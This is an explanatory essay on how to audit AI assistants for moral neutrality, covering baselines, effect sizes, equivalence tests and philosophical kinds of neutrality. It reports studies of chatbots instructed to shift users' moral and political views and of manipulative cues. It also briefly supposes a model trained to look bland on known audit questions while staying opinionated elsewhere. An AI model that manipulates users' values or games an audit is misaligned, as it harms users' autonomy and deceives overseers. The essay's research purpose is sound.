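# Auditing AI systems for moral neutrality

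## The question and the ideas it needs

An audit of an AI system for moral neutrality checks whether the system changes what its users think is right and wrong and, if so, whether it does this even-handedly. The subject draws on moral philosophy, the psychology of persuasion and the young practice of AI auditing. Much of the most closely related work is about political neutrality, which only partly overlaps with moral neutrality.

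Suppose two people ask the same assistant whether it is acceptable to put a parent in a care home. A woman whose father has dementia first believes that a daughter who can keep a parent at home must do so. By the end, she thinks she does her duty if he is safe and she visits often. A man with a frail mother starts by asking about cost and supervision, and ends up thinking he owes her more of his time than he had supposed. Neither change is large. The assistant gives both people much the same answer, doesn't lie, and doesn't tell either of them what to do.

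To judge whether that assistant is morally neutral, an auditor would need some idea of what each user would have come to think without it, perhaps after a web search or a talk with a sibling. The transcripts would not settle the question, since nearly identical words had opposite effects. The average change in the users' views would not settle it either, because one user became more lenient and the other stricter, so the average is about zero although both changed. Somebody would also have to decide whether a change caused by the assistant counts against it. The woman may have heard good reasons, and Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that being convinced by reasons can help a person grow morally.

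Moral influence here means any change in a person's moral judgements, values or conduct that comes from using a system. An auditor measures that influence against a baseline, such as no conversation, a web search or a talk with a sibling. A system is morally inert if its moral influence, measured against a stated baseline, stays within a stated small margin. "Neutral" is a looser word that can describe a system's aims, reasons, effects or treatment of rival outlooks. There is some evidence that chatbots can have moral influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so, and the shifts were still there two weeks later.

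### The four parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its purpose. In practice, an audit needs four things. The object is what the auditor examines, and the criterion is the property the object ought to have. The measurement is the procedure that shows how far the object has that property, and the threshold is the result that separates a pass from a fail.

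For the care-home assistant, the object might be the opinions of people who have used it. The criterion might be that using the assistant moves these opinions no further towards one view of filial duty than a web search would. The measurement might be a questionnaire, and the threshold might be an average difference of two points on a 100-point scale. Another auditor could change any of these and reach a different verdict on the same product, so a buyer learns very little from the phrase "morally neutral" alone.

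*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how to audit a system against fixed criteria. The auditor first learns how the system works and how people use it. The developer then submits documents as evidence that the system meets the criteria. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion, then checks whether the evidence is true. The audit ends with a published report and a certificate recording the outcome. This process requires criteria that exist before the audit begins, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise describes audits as typically assessing compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. No such standard exists for moral neutrality.

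How far to trust a pass is a separate question from where to set the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation, which measures or describes a system, from verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true. It sets out four assurance levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust, and the upper levels are meant to rule out deception by the company as well as honest error. Ruling out deception would matter in a neutrality audit because a developer that knew the test questions could train its assistant to be bland about care homes and leave it as opinionated as before about everything else.

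### Values, answers and people

An audit can examine the values a model expresses, the text of its answers, or how the people who use it change, and these three are easy to confuse.

Most audits with "ethics" in the name examine the model's values. In *Informed AI Regulation*, Chun and Elkins (2024) gave ethical dilemmas to eight language models, including GPT-4, to see how well the models reasoned and which values lay behind their answers. They reported a clear bias towards particular cultural norms, but did not set out to measure users. Even the evaluation of models is incomplete. According to *Position* (2026), current evaluations mostly use opinion surveys and questionnaires to compare a model's outputs with what people say they value, and seldom test whether the model can apply a structured moral principle to a case.

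In an audit of text, the auditor examines the answers themselves and checks, for instance, whether a reply about care homes gives the case for keeping a parent at home as fully as the case against. This costs less than studying people, and the auditor can repeat it every time the developer updates the model.

The change in people is the main subject here, and the other two objects matter as evidence about it. They should be connected to it because a model's dispositions shape its answers, and users read those answers. But the connection can fail at either step. A model that picks the utilitarian option in every quiz may still write a balanced reply to a worried daughter, and that reply may still change her view a lot if she had only ever heard one side. Stray (2025) notes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that researchers have given many models political quizzes,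 but the scores do not show whether talking with a model changes anybody's opinions.

There is direct evidence that a model's text is an unreliable guide to its effect on people, though it concerns manipulation (roughly, influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning) and not moral judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted how often a Google model used manipulative cues and measured how far the people talking with it changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so an auditor could not have relied on cue counts alone to judge the model's effect on participants.

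### The moral theories an auditor will meet

A criterion for moral neutrality has to specify which outlooks the system should be neutral between. Four outlooks come up repeatedly, and each would lead to a different approach to the care-home question.

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. The best-known consequentialists are utilitarians, who count everyone's well-being equally and think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A utilitarian would weigh the father's safety and loneliness against the daughter's exhaustion, and also consider the effects on her children and on the next family in the queue for a place.

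Deontology is the view that some duties bind us even when breaking them would produce a better result. If the daughter once promised her father that she would never send him away, that promise is itself a reason not to, however well the home would look after him.

Virtue ethics, which in the West goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate, honest and fair person would do in the daughter's place, and what sort of person the daughter would become by making each choice.

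Confucian role ethics is a modern reading of the Confucian tradition, associated with the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont. On this reading, people are who they are through their relationships, as daughter, father or neighbour, and acting well means living those roles well. The question is then whether the daughter can still be a proper daughter to a father who lives elsewhere. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius complains that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, when they feed their dogs and horses too. He asks for reverence, which may or may not require living together.

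Each of these traditions has internal disagreements. Utilitarians disagree about whether to judge single acts or general rules, and about what well-being is. Deontologists disagree about when an emergency justifies breaking a promise. Many scholars read Confucius as a virtue ethicist and reject the role-ethics interpretation. Two devout Confucian families may also reach opposite decisions about the same care home. An auditor who records one answer as "the Confucian answer" therefore takes a side in a disagreement among Confucians.

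Relying on principles that everybody accepts does not solve this problem. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) discuss proposed software that would advise each user based on that user's own moral commitments, within a few fixed limits such as never advising theft. They object that choosing the limits already privileges some moral principles over others, without a consensus to support the choice. For example, a rule against racial discrimination sounds uncontroversial, but it becomes contentious when a user wants to give preference to minority-owned businesses.

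Research on AI has also concentrated on two of the four, deontology and utilitarianism. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe these as the dominant frameworks in debates over machine morality and build their experiments around them. A test that scores only rules and outcomes could easily miss a change in how the man in the example understands being a son.

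### Experiments, significance and effect size

People's moral views change even without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a person's values vary over time and with context, and may shift quickly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. If newspapers report on exhausted carers for a month, opinions about care homes will probably soften, and a before-and-after survey of an assistant's users would make that change look like the assistant's effect.

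A randomised experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people either to talk with the assistant or to join a control group that gets the baseline. With enough people, both groups will have about the same mix of strict and lenient members. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the assistant caused the difference.

Take 200 people with ageing parents, 100 in each group. Afterwards everyone rates the statement "It is wrong to place a parent in a care home if you could manage at home" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The control group averages 50 and the assistant group 44. Ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, which is roughly how far a typical person sits from the group's average. Cohen's d is the gap divided by that spread:

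d = (50 − 44) / 20 = 0.3

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Statistical significance concerns how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. If the assistant had no effect, a gap of six points or more in either direction would still appear in about 3.5 per cent of such experiments. This proportion, 0.035, is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

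Significance depends heavily on the number of people. With only 20 in each group, the same six-point gap has a p-value of about 0.35, though d is still 0.3. Those data would be compatible with anything from a seven-point shift towards strictness to a nineteen-point shift towards leniency. With 10,000 in each group, a gap of just over half a point would be significant, at a d of 0.03. So "no significant effect" is a bad threshold for moral inertness, because a company could pass by recruiting too few people. The threshold has to be an effect size, and the sample has to be large enough to rule out anything bigger.

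Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots, one arguing from rules and the other from overall welfare. Before the conversations, the groups' scores for rule-based thinking differed by a d of 0.02, about what random assignment should produce. Immediately afterward, the difference was 0.90. Both groups talked with a chatbot, so the second figure measures how far apart two opposed chatbots left people. An audit of a single assistant would need to compare its users with people who talked with no chatbot, which this result does not do.

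### Existing standards and certificates

No standard or certificate for moral neutrality or moral inertness appears to exist. What exists tests neighbouring properties.

The IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd for the ethics of AI products. Its experts agree the scope with the developer, identify the product's ethical risks and the relevant criteria, assess the evidence and award a mark. The IEEE lists the programme's principles as transparency, accountability, privacy and the mitigation of algorithmic bias. An AI assistant in a care home could do well on all four and still change its users' sense of duty. The audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing* cover safety and security, so they would not detect this change either.

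US government purchasing rules require language models to be neutral, but the neutrality is political and applies to the models' output. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Vendors must provide a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. The memo sets no minimum score. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause on the same principles. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected with three allied organisations that the draft never explained how a developer should implement or measure those principles.

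The GSA partly backed down. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, although the government keeps the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". By contrast, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes Pentagon templates from the same month that carry the original principles into military contracts.

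China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has all four parts of an audit. The object is the content a model generates. The criterion is the absence of 31 listed risks, eight of them under the heading of violating socialist core values. The measurement, under the standard's reference method, uses a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The threshold is that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers contain none of the risks. So a complete audit of value-laden text is feasible. However, the criterion is openly partisan, and because the test examines only the text, a model could pass it while greatly changing its users' moral views.

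The closest existing test on people is the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues. Across nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India, 10,101 participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group read information cards. Everyone then rated the belief again and did tasks that tested whether they would act on it, including one with money at stake. Much of this design would suit the care-home audit if an ordinary assistant replaced the advocate and the questions were about what children owe their parents. The control group would have to change, because the cards also favoured one side, and comparing the assistant with slanted reading would make its influence look smaller than it is.

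## What it would mean for a system to have no moral effect

An assistant's moral influence is the difference between two situations, and each user lives through only one of them. Nobody can observe what the woman whose father has dementia would have thought if she had never opened the assistant. Statisticians write down both outcomes anyway. For person i and a moral measure Y, such as the 0-to-100 rating of the care-home statement:

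effect on person i = Yᵢ(system) − Yᵢ(baseline)

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, apply this notation to chatbots and point out that the user helps write the conversation. If a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude, the therapist will probably calm it down and the troll will trade insults with it. Random assignment therefore reveals the effect of getting that chatbot, but not the effect of the conversation that followed. This is enough for an auditor, because a buyer wants to know what happens when people get one system rather than another. If the system fails, however, the experiment won't show which of its behaviors caused the failure.

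### Individuals, averages and the spread of views

A system is individually inert if its effect on every user is smaller than a stated margin. It is inert on average if the mean effect is smaller than the margin. It is inert for the spread of views if users' views end up about as far apart as they would under the baseline. Each of these conditions is stricter than neutrality of effects, which allows a system to change people as long as no outlook gains relative to the others.

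Suppose 1,000 people use the care-home assistant, and it moves 500 of them up by one point and 500 down by one point. The mean effect is (500 × 1 + 500 × −1) / 1,000 = 0, even though the assistant affected everyone.

The effect on the spread depends on which users moved in which direction. Say the lenient half of users would otherwise have been at 40 and the strict half at 60, which gives a standard deviation of 10. If each half moves one point away from the other, to 39 and 61, the standard deviation rises to 11. If each half moves one point towards the other, it falls to 9. The average stays at 50 in both cases.

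A system can influence users a great deal even if the spread of their opinions doesn't change. If the woman goes from 60 to 40 and the man with the frail mother goes from 40 to 60, a chart of users' opinions looks the same as before, though both have reversed their positions.

Individual inertness, meaning that the system changes nobody's views, is the strictest of these properties, and no randomised experiment can confirm it without further assumptions. If the distribution of views differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the system changed somebody, but matching distributions don't show that it changed nobody, because many people's views may have changed in ways that cancelled out. Comparing subgroups, such as people who began strict and people who began lenient, can reveal some of these changes, but it still produces averages, which can hide opposing changes within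 a subgroup.

Some data suggest that an average can hide large differences between people. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people rated moral values today and 100 years ago, before and after talking with an AI. Among those who talked with a modern model, the perceived decline in morality shrank by 0.21 points on average. The standard deviation of the individual changes was 0.91, more than four times the average. If the changes followed a bell curve, about two in five of these people perceived a greater decline after the conversation. Some of that variation must be noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice. Measuring how much would require a group that answered twice without a conversation. The ratings also concern beliefs about society's morals, which may be easier to shift than a person's own.

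A crude measure can also make a system appear to have no effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of belief in general, found that users could keep the same final decision while becoming more or less sure of it. Some moved away from the AI's position. An auditor who asked only "Is it wrong, yes or no?" would miss the change in someone who still says yes but now has serious doubts.

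### Compared with what?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that any claim that an AI influenced a person needs a baseline for comparison. Their baseline is a system that always does nothing. They call the way a person's preferences would develop under that system the natural evolution, and they say a system has influence if it changes the probabilities of the different courses those preferences might take. This definition is very strict, because any change in probability counts, however small, and the definition covers how the preferences develop along the way as well as where they end up.

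An auditor of a real product can choose from several baselines, which can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose users of the care-home assistant end up with an average score of 44, and the auditor allows a difference of four points, or 0.2 standard deviations on the scale used earlier. The control averages below are invented, and the samples are so large that chance does not affect the verdicts.

| Baseline | Control average | Assistant minus control | Verdict |
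|---|---:|---:|---|
| No conversation | 50 | −6 | Fail |
| Reflection alone | 49 | −5 | Fail |
| Web search | 46 | −2 | Pass |
| Talk with a sibling | 53 | −9 | Fail |
| Earlier model | 45 | −1 | Pass |

Each comparison answers a different practical question. If the control group has no conversation, the effect attributed to the assistant includes the effect of stopping to think about one's parents. Asking the control group to reflect alone removes that part. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used another control, in which people talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. This removes the effect of chatting with a machine but not the effect of thinking about the issue.

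Experiments on political opinion show the same dependence on the baseline. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain researched two political topics, some with a chatbot and the rest with a search engine. Two topics they did not research served as a comparison. Researching a topic shifted agreement towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones by 0.23 on the scale of the statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.33). The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.16). With a margin of 0.2, the chatbots would pass against web search, but the comparison with unresearched topics would not support a pass.

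In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report a similar pattern for knowledge. People who used ChatGPT learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

A persuasive baseline can reduce the effect an audit measures without eliminating it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o, instructed to persuade, moved British adults' political opinions 2.94 points further than a written message from the same model. This was 41 per cent more, so the message moved people by about seven points and the conversation by about ten. An auditor who used the message as the baseline would report only the roughly three-point difference, which is less than a third of the conversation's effect.

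An earlier model is a convenient baseline for a developer, but comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a long drift. If each new version moves users one point further towards leniency than the last, every version passes with a four-point margin, but the eleventh leaves users ten points more lenient than the first did.

### Whether the choice of baseline can be neutral

Using no conversation as the baseline favours the influences that already shaped people's views, even though it seems modest because it adds nothing to them. Those views came from parents, newspapers, advertisers and neighbours, and an auditor who treats every departure from them as a fault protects whatever influence came first. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation but call it insufficient where existing preferences encode harm,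 as with discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone must then make a moral decision about which preferences are harmful.

If an audit compares an assistant with a human adviser, the adviser's own moral outlook becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline is local opinion instead, the result depends on where the audit is done. In a town where nearly everyone thinks daughters must care for their parents at home, an assistant would pass only if it left people about as strict on this as their neighbours are. The same assistant might fail in a town where people hold different views.

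In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a more natural standard for systems that choose what people see online. Ideally they would have compared users with someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it, but no such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks at random. A random recommender doesn't favor any item, but it can only pick from what people have published. In a random sample of writing about care homes, for example, the groups that write the most would have the most influence.

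The strongest candidate for a neutral baseline is what people would do without the product. An auditor can give one group access to the assistant and leave another to do whatever it likes instead, such as searching the web, calling a relative or forgetting the question. Choosing this baseline doesn't require ranking moral outlooks, and measuring how far the assistant's users differ from it doesn't endorse it. The auditor makes a moral commitment when they say that a good system should stay close to it. An auditor can therefore report influence against several baselines without taking a moral side, but turning one of those measurements into a pass mark requires a moral judgment.

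### How to show that an effect is absent

After setting a baseline and a margin, the auditor still has to show that the effect lies inside the margin. A non-significant result does not show this, though researchers often treat it as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them drew this conclusion from a non-significant result.

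Equivalence testing, which comes from drug research, reverses the burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin, then tries to reject that assumption with two one-sided tests, because the effect could be too large in either direction. If each test has the usual 5 per cent error rate, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, fits inside the margin.

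Take a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and an observed difference of 0.05. With n people in each group, the interval is approximately:

0.05 ± 1.645 × √(2/n)

With 100 people per group, the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28. Its upper end is outside the margin, so the system fails the equivalence test. With 1,000 per group, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12, and the system passes. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case. Failing an equivalence test means only that the auditor cannot yet rule out a large effect.

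Lakens calculates that a study needs 429 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing at a margin of 0.2 when the true effect is zero. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number to 1,713.

In one of his examples, an original study with 21 people in each condition had found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgements much harsher. In a replication with 184 people, the average judgements were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and the equivalence test excluded effects larger than 0.384 points. That is good evidence against the original finding, but it would not show that organic food has no moral effect at a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. That margin is only 0.18 points here, and the 90 per cent interval extends past it in both directions, from about −0.19 to 0.25 points.

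The same check weakens a claim that a chatbot had no moral effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* states that its control agent, which did not try to persuade anyone, "produced no changes" in moral judgements. The study had 53 participants, each of whom talked with both agents. By Lakens's formula, a before-and-after comparison needs about 215 people to reliably exclude average changes larger than 0.2 standard deviations of the change scores. With 53, the study could reliably exclude only average changes larger than about 0.4.

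Luettgau and colleagues set a margin of 0.05 in advance. Their interval for the difference between chatbots and search in belief in true and false information ran from −0.09 to 0.13. It enclosed the margin, and they took this as support for no difference. But to show equivalence, the interval usually has to fit inside the margin. Their data suggest that any difference is modest but do not establish equivalence within the margin they chose. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), an audit of the text of models' answers, is more careful. It compared a moral test with its mirrored version and found differences on 8 of 19 contrasts. It warned that, because it had defined no margin, the other 11 were not evidence of equivalence.

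Testing many moral questions makes an audit much harder to pass. Suppose an auditor tests 20 unrelated questions, and a perfectly inert system has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. The auditor must either recruit far more people or decide in advance which questions matter most.

### Who sets the margin?

Lakens notes that regulators often set the margin in drug development, for instance by treating differences of up to 20 per cent as clinically irrelevant. He thinks such general rules are unlikely in psychology and perhaps undesirable. If neither theory nor a cost-benefit analysis provides a margin, he suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the statistical power to detect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used this method to test whether attitude change depended on a model's supposed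 nationality, with a resulting margin of 0.28 standard deviations.

That is sensible for a researcher with a limited budget, but in a certification scheme it would reward weak studies, since with 100 people per group the method gives a margin of about 0.41. Somebody other than the developer should set the margin before the study begins and explain why a smaller effect would be tolerable. The tolerable effect may well differ between questions. People who would accept a four-point shift in opinion about care homes might not accept the same shift about violence against children.

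The decision is harder when a system has many users. Suppose a billion people use the assistant, their views follow a bell curve centred on 50, and anyone above 50 counts as agreeing that care homes are wrong. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations, or one point on the scale, would move a net 20 million people from agreement to disagreement. A shift of 0.2, at the edge of the margin, would move about 79 million.

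These numbers don't prove that the margin is too wide. Most of those people would have moved only a few points, and a popular television drama might shift views as much. But the average would also be one point if 2 per cent of users moved 50 points each and everyone else stayed the same. In that case, 20 million people would have radically changed their views of their duties, and an auditor who looked only at the average could not distinguish this case from the first.

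### Limits on influence over time

A single experiment captures one comparison, but people may use an assistant for years. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called bounded influence, which limits how far a system may move a person's preferences over a whole period. They use "preferences" broadly, to include values as well as passing wants. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's way of behaving and π₀ the baseline's. The gap at time t is the distance d between the expected preferences under each:

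gapₜ = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The system must keep each gap within a per-step limit and the sum of all gaps within a cumulative budget. Suppose an auditor checks weekly, with a limit of two points and a budget of 20. An assistant that keeps a user one point from where she would otherwise have been stays within the weekly limit but uses up its budget in 20 weeks. An assistant that moves her three points for a single week breaks the limit immediately, though it has used only three points of its budget.

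Kanwal and Tran's per-step limit restricts distance from the baseline path, although they describe it as a control on the speed of change. If a user drifts half a point further from that path every week, the gap reaches 2.5 points in week five and breaks the limit, even though the drift is slow. To control speed, an auditor would have to limit how much the gap changes from one week to the next. Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite effects can also cancel out, so a system equally likely to push someone up or down by the same amount can have a gap of zero.

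Kanwal and Tran sketch the proposal without specifying the limit, the budget, the measure of distance or the baseline, though they suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education.

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had used a penalty instead of a limit. They scored their recommender on engagement, meaning how much the chosen items appealed to the user at the time. They also scored it on how well the same items would have suited the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender. A system that changed people's tastes and then served the new tastes would score well on engagement and badly on the other two measures.

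Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences concerned online content, not morality. Without the penalty, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the random-recommender standard. With it, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which the researchers call slight but a company might not accept voluntarily. A penalty also allows a large shift in preferences if there is enough engagement to offset it, whereas a firm limit does not. The researchers warn against a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static.

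### Whether a useful adviser can be inert

There is a simple argument that moral inertness and usefulness exclude each other:

1. People ask for moral advice when they are unsure, or may be wrong, about something that matters to their decision.
2. Advice is useful only if it sometimes gives them facts, distinctions or reasons that they would not otherwise have had.
3. When reasonable people learn such things, some of them change their moral judgements or their conduct.
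4. Any such change, good or bad, is moral influence.
5. So a useful moral adviser has moral influence on some of its users.

Formal work by Carroll and colleagues (2024) gives this some support. They considered a rule under which a system may serve people's preferences only if those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Under this rule, doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in most of their examples. They add that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. However, their examples are deliberately simple, and a rule that allowed small differences would leave a system more room to act.

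The second premise is the weakest, because advice can be useful without adding anything new. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbot users finished their research 6 to 10 per cent faster than search users, with very similar changes in belief. A system can therefore be useful and nearly inert when the baseline is a good alternative source. The conclusion also concerns individuals, so an adviser that makes some people stricter and others more lenient can still be inert on average. The argument does refute the narrower claim that an adviser could help people think through moral questions while leaving every one of them where they would have been with no advice.

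Whether a tool has moral influence depends on the baseline and on how broadly influence is defined. Even a calculator, which offers no moral reasons, can affect a moral judgment. If the daughter adds up the cost of nursing at home on one and finds that it would use up her children's education fund, she may stop thinking that she has to provide that care. The calculator had moral influence compared with leaving the sum undone, but none compared with doing it on paper.

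A calendar reminder to visit a relative gives its user no new information and may not change any of his beliefs. But if it leads a man with a frail mother to visit her weekly instead of monthly, it has changed his conduct, and that counts as a moral effect. He set the reminder himself because he wanted to become a more attentive son. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed, and they separate permissible change from manipulation partly on that basis. The user would clearly welcome the reminder's influence, but an audit for inertness would still penalize it.

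A tutor who explains a moral argument is the hardest case. She wants the student to understand, for example, why a promise to a parent might bind even when breaking it would make everyone happier. The student may fully understand the argument and still reject it, so good teaching need not change anyone's mind. Across many students and many arguments, though, it would be strange if nobody's views ever changed. Compared with another competent tutor, she could well have no moral effect. Compared with no lesson, she could guarantee that she had no effect on any student only by leaving out every argument that might convince one of them, or by working to undo an argument's effect when it did.

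## Kinds of neutrality and whether any can be achieved

A developer may accept that a useful AI adviser will change some people's minds and still want it not to favour one moral outlook over others. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a similar ideal for states, called liberal neutrality. It holds that a state should not take sides between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worth living. For example, if one citizen lives for God and another for music, the state should not try to settle which of them is right.

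Defenders of liberal neutrality wanted the state to be neutral about how people should live, but not about whether murder or slavery is wrong. People ask AI assistants both kinds of question, so the debate over liberal neutrality can help an auditor but does not supply a ready-made standard.

### Intentions, policies and effects

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, starts from a simple model of government. With intentions I, the state adopts policy P, which people can expect to have effects E. He defines four kinds of neutrality by what would violate them:

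- **Neutrality of aim:** the state adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the state's fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good.
- **Neutrality of effects:** compared with an appropriate baseline, a policy makes some conception of the good more or less successful, and the state does not offset this by doing as much for its rivals.
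- **Neutrality of treatment:** the state's policies are more accommodating, or less accommodating, of some conceptions of the good than of others.

Aim and justification belong to I, effects to E, and treatment to P itself. A conception of the good can be "successful" by gaining followers or by becoming easier for its existing followers to live by. The list isn't complete. Gaus, in another paper called *Liberal Neutrality*, notes that philosophers have also used "neutrality" for a ban on enforcing moral character and for a general stance of impartiality.

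Patten added neutrality of treatment because he thought the older kinds led to implausible conclusions. Suppose legislators establish a church and give it privileges that no other religion gets. They don't know whether its teachings are true, but they expect citizens to respect the state more if it is tied to the majority's religion. They want a more effective state because it would be useful. On Patten's reading, their intentions are neutral, even though establishing a church is a clear case of taking sides.

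An established church fails the test of neutral effects, but so does nearly every other policy. When a state protects freedom of belief, dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers whom a harsher regime would have kept. When it distributes income fairly, people with expensive tastes find it harder to satisfy them. Liberals don't think the state owes either group compensation, and Patten concludes that they don't believe in a general duty of neutral effects. Defenders of neutrality therefore face a dilemma, because requiring neutral effects would rule out almost every policy, while the other reading of neutrality permits an established church.

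A defender of neutral intentions can partly avoid this problem by also forbidding the state to favour one outlook as a means to a neutral end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains. This rules out building up a church to keep the peace. It less clearly rules out using the church's prestige for state ceremonies when the state foresees, but does not intend, that the church will grow.

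### Equal treatment and three ways to provide it

Neutrality of treatment concerns what the state contributes, not the results. Patten illustrates this with a philanthropist who has two worthy projects to fund. She could give each the same sum, or whatever would make them equally successful. The two rules usually lead to different gifts, so equal inputs and equal results are separate goals.

He gives two examples from government. In the first, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and the goods used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent. This is unequal treatment even if nobody changes their way of life because of it and officials think equally well of both. In the second, a council opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games while the cricketers can't raise two teams. The council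 has treated the two sports equally, because it gave the players identical rights, but the effects are very unequal.

Patten describes three strategies for equal treatment. Under privatisation, the state sets general rules and otherwise stays out, as when it separates church and state. Under generic entanglement, it provides things that people need whatever they believe, such as a fire brigade that protects synagogues along with everyone else's buildings. Under evenhandedness, the state supports particular ways of life but gives comparable support to others, so a council that builds a skateboard park also provides swimming pools and squash courts.

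An assistant could use similar strategies for the care-home question. It could decline to discuss whether care homes are wrong, which resembles privatisation. It could explain the fees, the law and the waiting list, which would help a strict daughter as much as a lenient one. Or it could be evenhanded and present the case for several views of filial duty. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists eight techniques for approximating political neutrality. Some of them, such as refusing to answer or presenting all reasonable views, resemble these strategies.

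### An answer about assisted dying

Patten wrote about governments and did not apply his categories to chatbots. The following case is invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end her life. The assistant gives 300 words to each side. Most readers already know the arguments in favour, about suffering and personal choice, from the news. Few have heard from disabled people who fear that doctors and relatives would come to see their lives as expendable. Afterwards, readers average 54 on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 100 (never wrong), while a control group that read nothing averages 62.

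| Kind of neutrality | What the auditor must find out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Did the developer choose this format to move opinion? | Pass, if not |
| Justification | Did the developer's reason assume that one side is better? | Pass, if not |
| Effects | How do readers' views compare with the control group's? | Fail |
| Treatment | Did both sides get equal help? | Pass, if space is the measure |

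The same 600 words can pass or fail on aim, depending on why the developer gave both sides equal space. They pass if the developer was responding to customers' complaints about one-sided answers, but fail if it chose the format because testing had shown that equal space lowers support for assisted dying. A developer can also be neutral in aim but not in justification. A religious developer might give both sides equal space because it believes that its faith is true and requires fairness to opponents. It isn't trying to make the faith more popular, but its reason depends on the value of one outlook.

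The answer's failure to be neutral in its effects depends on the baseline, as with any measure of influence, and on what counts as success. Opposition to assisted dying gained support, but the answer did not make it easier or harder for a patient to obtain or refuse assisted dying.

The developer could correct the shift by lengthening the case for assisted dying until readers averaged 62 again. The assistant would then have neutral effects but would no longer treat the sides equally. When an audience knows one side much better than the other, a developer may have to choose between neutral effects and equal treatment.

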